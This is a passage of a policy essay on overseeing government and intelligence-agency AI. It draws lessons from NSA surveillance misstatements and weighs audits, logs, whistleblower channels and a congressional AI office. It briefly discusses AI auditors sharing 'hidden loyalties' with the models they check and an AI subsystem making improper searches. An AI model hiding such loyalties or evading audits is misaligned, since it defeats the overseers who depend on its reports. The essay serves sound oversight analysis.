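Clapper's staff could see that his answer to the senator was misleading. One of them could have asked a panel to decide whether his office should withdraw it, though complaining about the head of the intelligence agencies would have taken courage. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often discouraged people from using such channels, and that retaliation sometimes happens despite the rules. She would extend whistleblower protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That wording fits a report about a dangerous AI model better than a report about a misleading answer to a senator.

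The Senate bill would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days of learning that the whistleblowers plan to contact the intelligence committees. A further whistleblower amendment from Senator Wyden failed by one vote, with all nine Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee voting against it.

### Checking the system directly

Reporting duties leave overseers dependent on what the agency writes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a stronger safeguard in their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups. AI projects would disclose what their systems can do, who uses them and for what, how much computing power each use takes, and how developers trained the systems to behave. Where secrecy prevents publication, the projects would still give the information to several groups, including many of their own employees, outside experts, and more than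 one legislator from each major party. Independent auditors would have enough access to verify the disclosures and judge whether any redactions are justified.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, which would become federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious behavior to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine national security AI.

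Direct checks could have quickly exposed the errors in the NSA's descriptions. The table shows how many randomly chosen items an overseer would need to examine to have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one example. The first three rows use the NSA's counts from 2009 and 2011, and the last uses the invented AI subsystem from the earlier example about a man in Ohio.

| What the overseer is looking for | How common it is | Items to check |
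|---|---|---|
| A number on the alert list without RAS approval | 89 percent | 2 |
| A bundle of messages in upstream collection | 10 percent | 29 |
| An upstream bundle containing a purely domestic message | 0.02 percent | About 15,000 |
| An improper search by the AI subsystem | 0.01 percent | About 30,000 |

Anyone who compared two numbers on the alert list with the NSA's approval records would almost certainly have discovered that the description was false. A small sample can easily show that a system works differently from its description, but it is likely to miss rare violations. To find those, an overseer needs software that checks every entry. In 2006, the NSA inspector general's office recommended a simple version of this, a regular comparison of searches with approved numbers. It might have missed the alert list, which did not search the stored records, but it could have caught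 many of the searches that analysts made by hand with unapproved numbers.

But access alone is not enough. The same inspector general's office could have examined the alert list but relied on the directorate's description instead. An engineer shown a bundle of messages would have seen nothing unusual. The person examining the data can notice the discrepancy only if they also know what the agency told the judge.

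This weakens one argument for the House version of the intelligence bill, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed in July. The bill would give the inspector general for the intelligence agencies law enforcement powers. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued that such powers could have "identified misconduct sooner" in earlier periods of abuse, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The powers might help an investigator find out whether an official lied, but nobody needed them to read the alert list.

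### What direct access would require

Congress would need technical staff with clearances, and most members' offices cannot provide them. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office so that Congress would not depend on executive branch bodies to assess the executive branch's AI. The office would have its own experts, secure computers for classified systems, and the ability to run some evaluations. It would still rely heavily on tests by agencies and outside groups, so its staff would have to know how to find faults in those tests.

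The office would also need a lot of computing power. If an AI subsystem made a million retrievals a night and a person could check one a minute, keeping up would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Overseers would have to use AI to read the logs, and they would need some assurance that they could trust that AI too. The Forethought paper warns that a single centralized project might not be able to audit itself reliably, because the auditing systems could share the hidden loyalties they were meant to find. For the same reason, it recommends that auditors see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it, as well as its answers.

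Finally, overseers need a legal right to run tests that the agency did not choose. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Energy Department must let the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board into its facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but the department can reject them. Congress could give inspectors a similar right to examine an AGI project without giving them control of it.

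Leaks are the most obvious risk. A complete log of an intelligence agency's AI use would show whom the agency was watching and what it knew, so a foreign spy would value it nearly as much as the intelligence itself. The log would also contain Americans' messages. The NSA made a similar privacy argument in 2012 when it declined to estimate how many Americans' communications it had collected. Inspectors could reduce both risks by working on site at the agency and taking away only their findings, as long as the agency could not edit them.

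Another drawback is delay. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely because developers may be unable to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models, and officials racing China would resist them. A compromise like Judge Walton's in 2009, which let the NSA keep collecting phone records but restricted its searches, might work for some AI systems. An AGI project could keep running a model but lose permission to use it on certain data. That would not help if running the model at all were dangerous.

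Agencies can also win over the people who check them. Few people understand advanced AI, and many of them have worked for its developers or hope to. The intelligence committees already depend on agencies for information and hear about their successes in secret. O'Keefe would divide most of the new office's staff between the majority and minority parties, so that a chair who trusted the agency could not control all the expert advice.

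The 2026 bills could create a conflict of interest within the intelligence agencies. The Senate bill would have the agencies' chief AI officer review how they test AI and track incidents, and the House bill would have the same officer lead AI adoption. An official whose success depends on agencies using more AI has a reason to accept weak tests. Patel suggests separating the two roles, but warns that this could leave the reviewers with little influence.

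### When the overseer already knows

Direct access would not have changed what happened after Clapper's answer, because Senator Wyden and most of the committee already knew about the phone records program. The executive branch had largely met its duty to inform them. Another classified report would have given them no new information, and secrecy rules would still have kept them from telling the public.

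Some of the proposals might have made Wyden's question unnecessary. The Forethought proposal would make redacted accounts of important AI uses public, with auditors checking the redactions. Patel suggests that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories. Such a summary in 2012 could have stated that the NSA held Americans' phone records in bulk without revealing how it searched them. But officials considered even the program's existence secret, so they would have removed that line unless an auditor had the power to overrule them.

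A narrower remedy would be a duty to withdraw false public testimony. The surveillance court's Rule 13 already requires the government to correct false statements to the court immediately. Neither Hastings-Woodhouse's design nor the Senate bill includes a similar rule for statements to the public. Under such a rule, an official who learned that an answer was wrong could be required to announce within a few days that nobody should rely on it, without explaining why. If the official refused, an inspector general could make the announcement. A withdrawal would reveal that the answer concealed something, but that prospect would give officials a reason not to issue false denials.

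The notice assurance needs a different remedy because the government gave it to the Supreme Court, and none of these proposals has anyone check what the government tells the Court. The AI logs would not have helped either, since the relevant facts were in prosecutors' case files. AI could cause the same problem again if it led investigators to a suspect and prosecutors then relied only on evidence gathered afterwards. Congress could require the Justice Department to publish the number of defendants it notified each year. In October 2012 the total under Section 702 would have been zero, and publishing it would not have identified any target.
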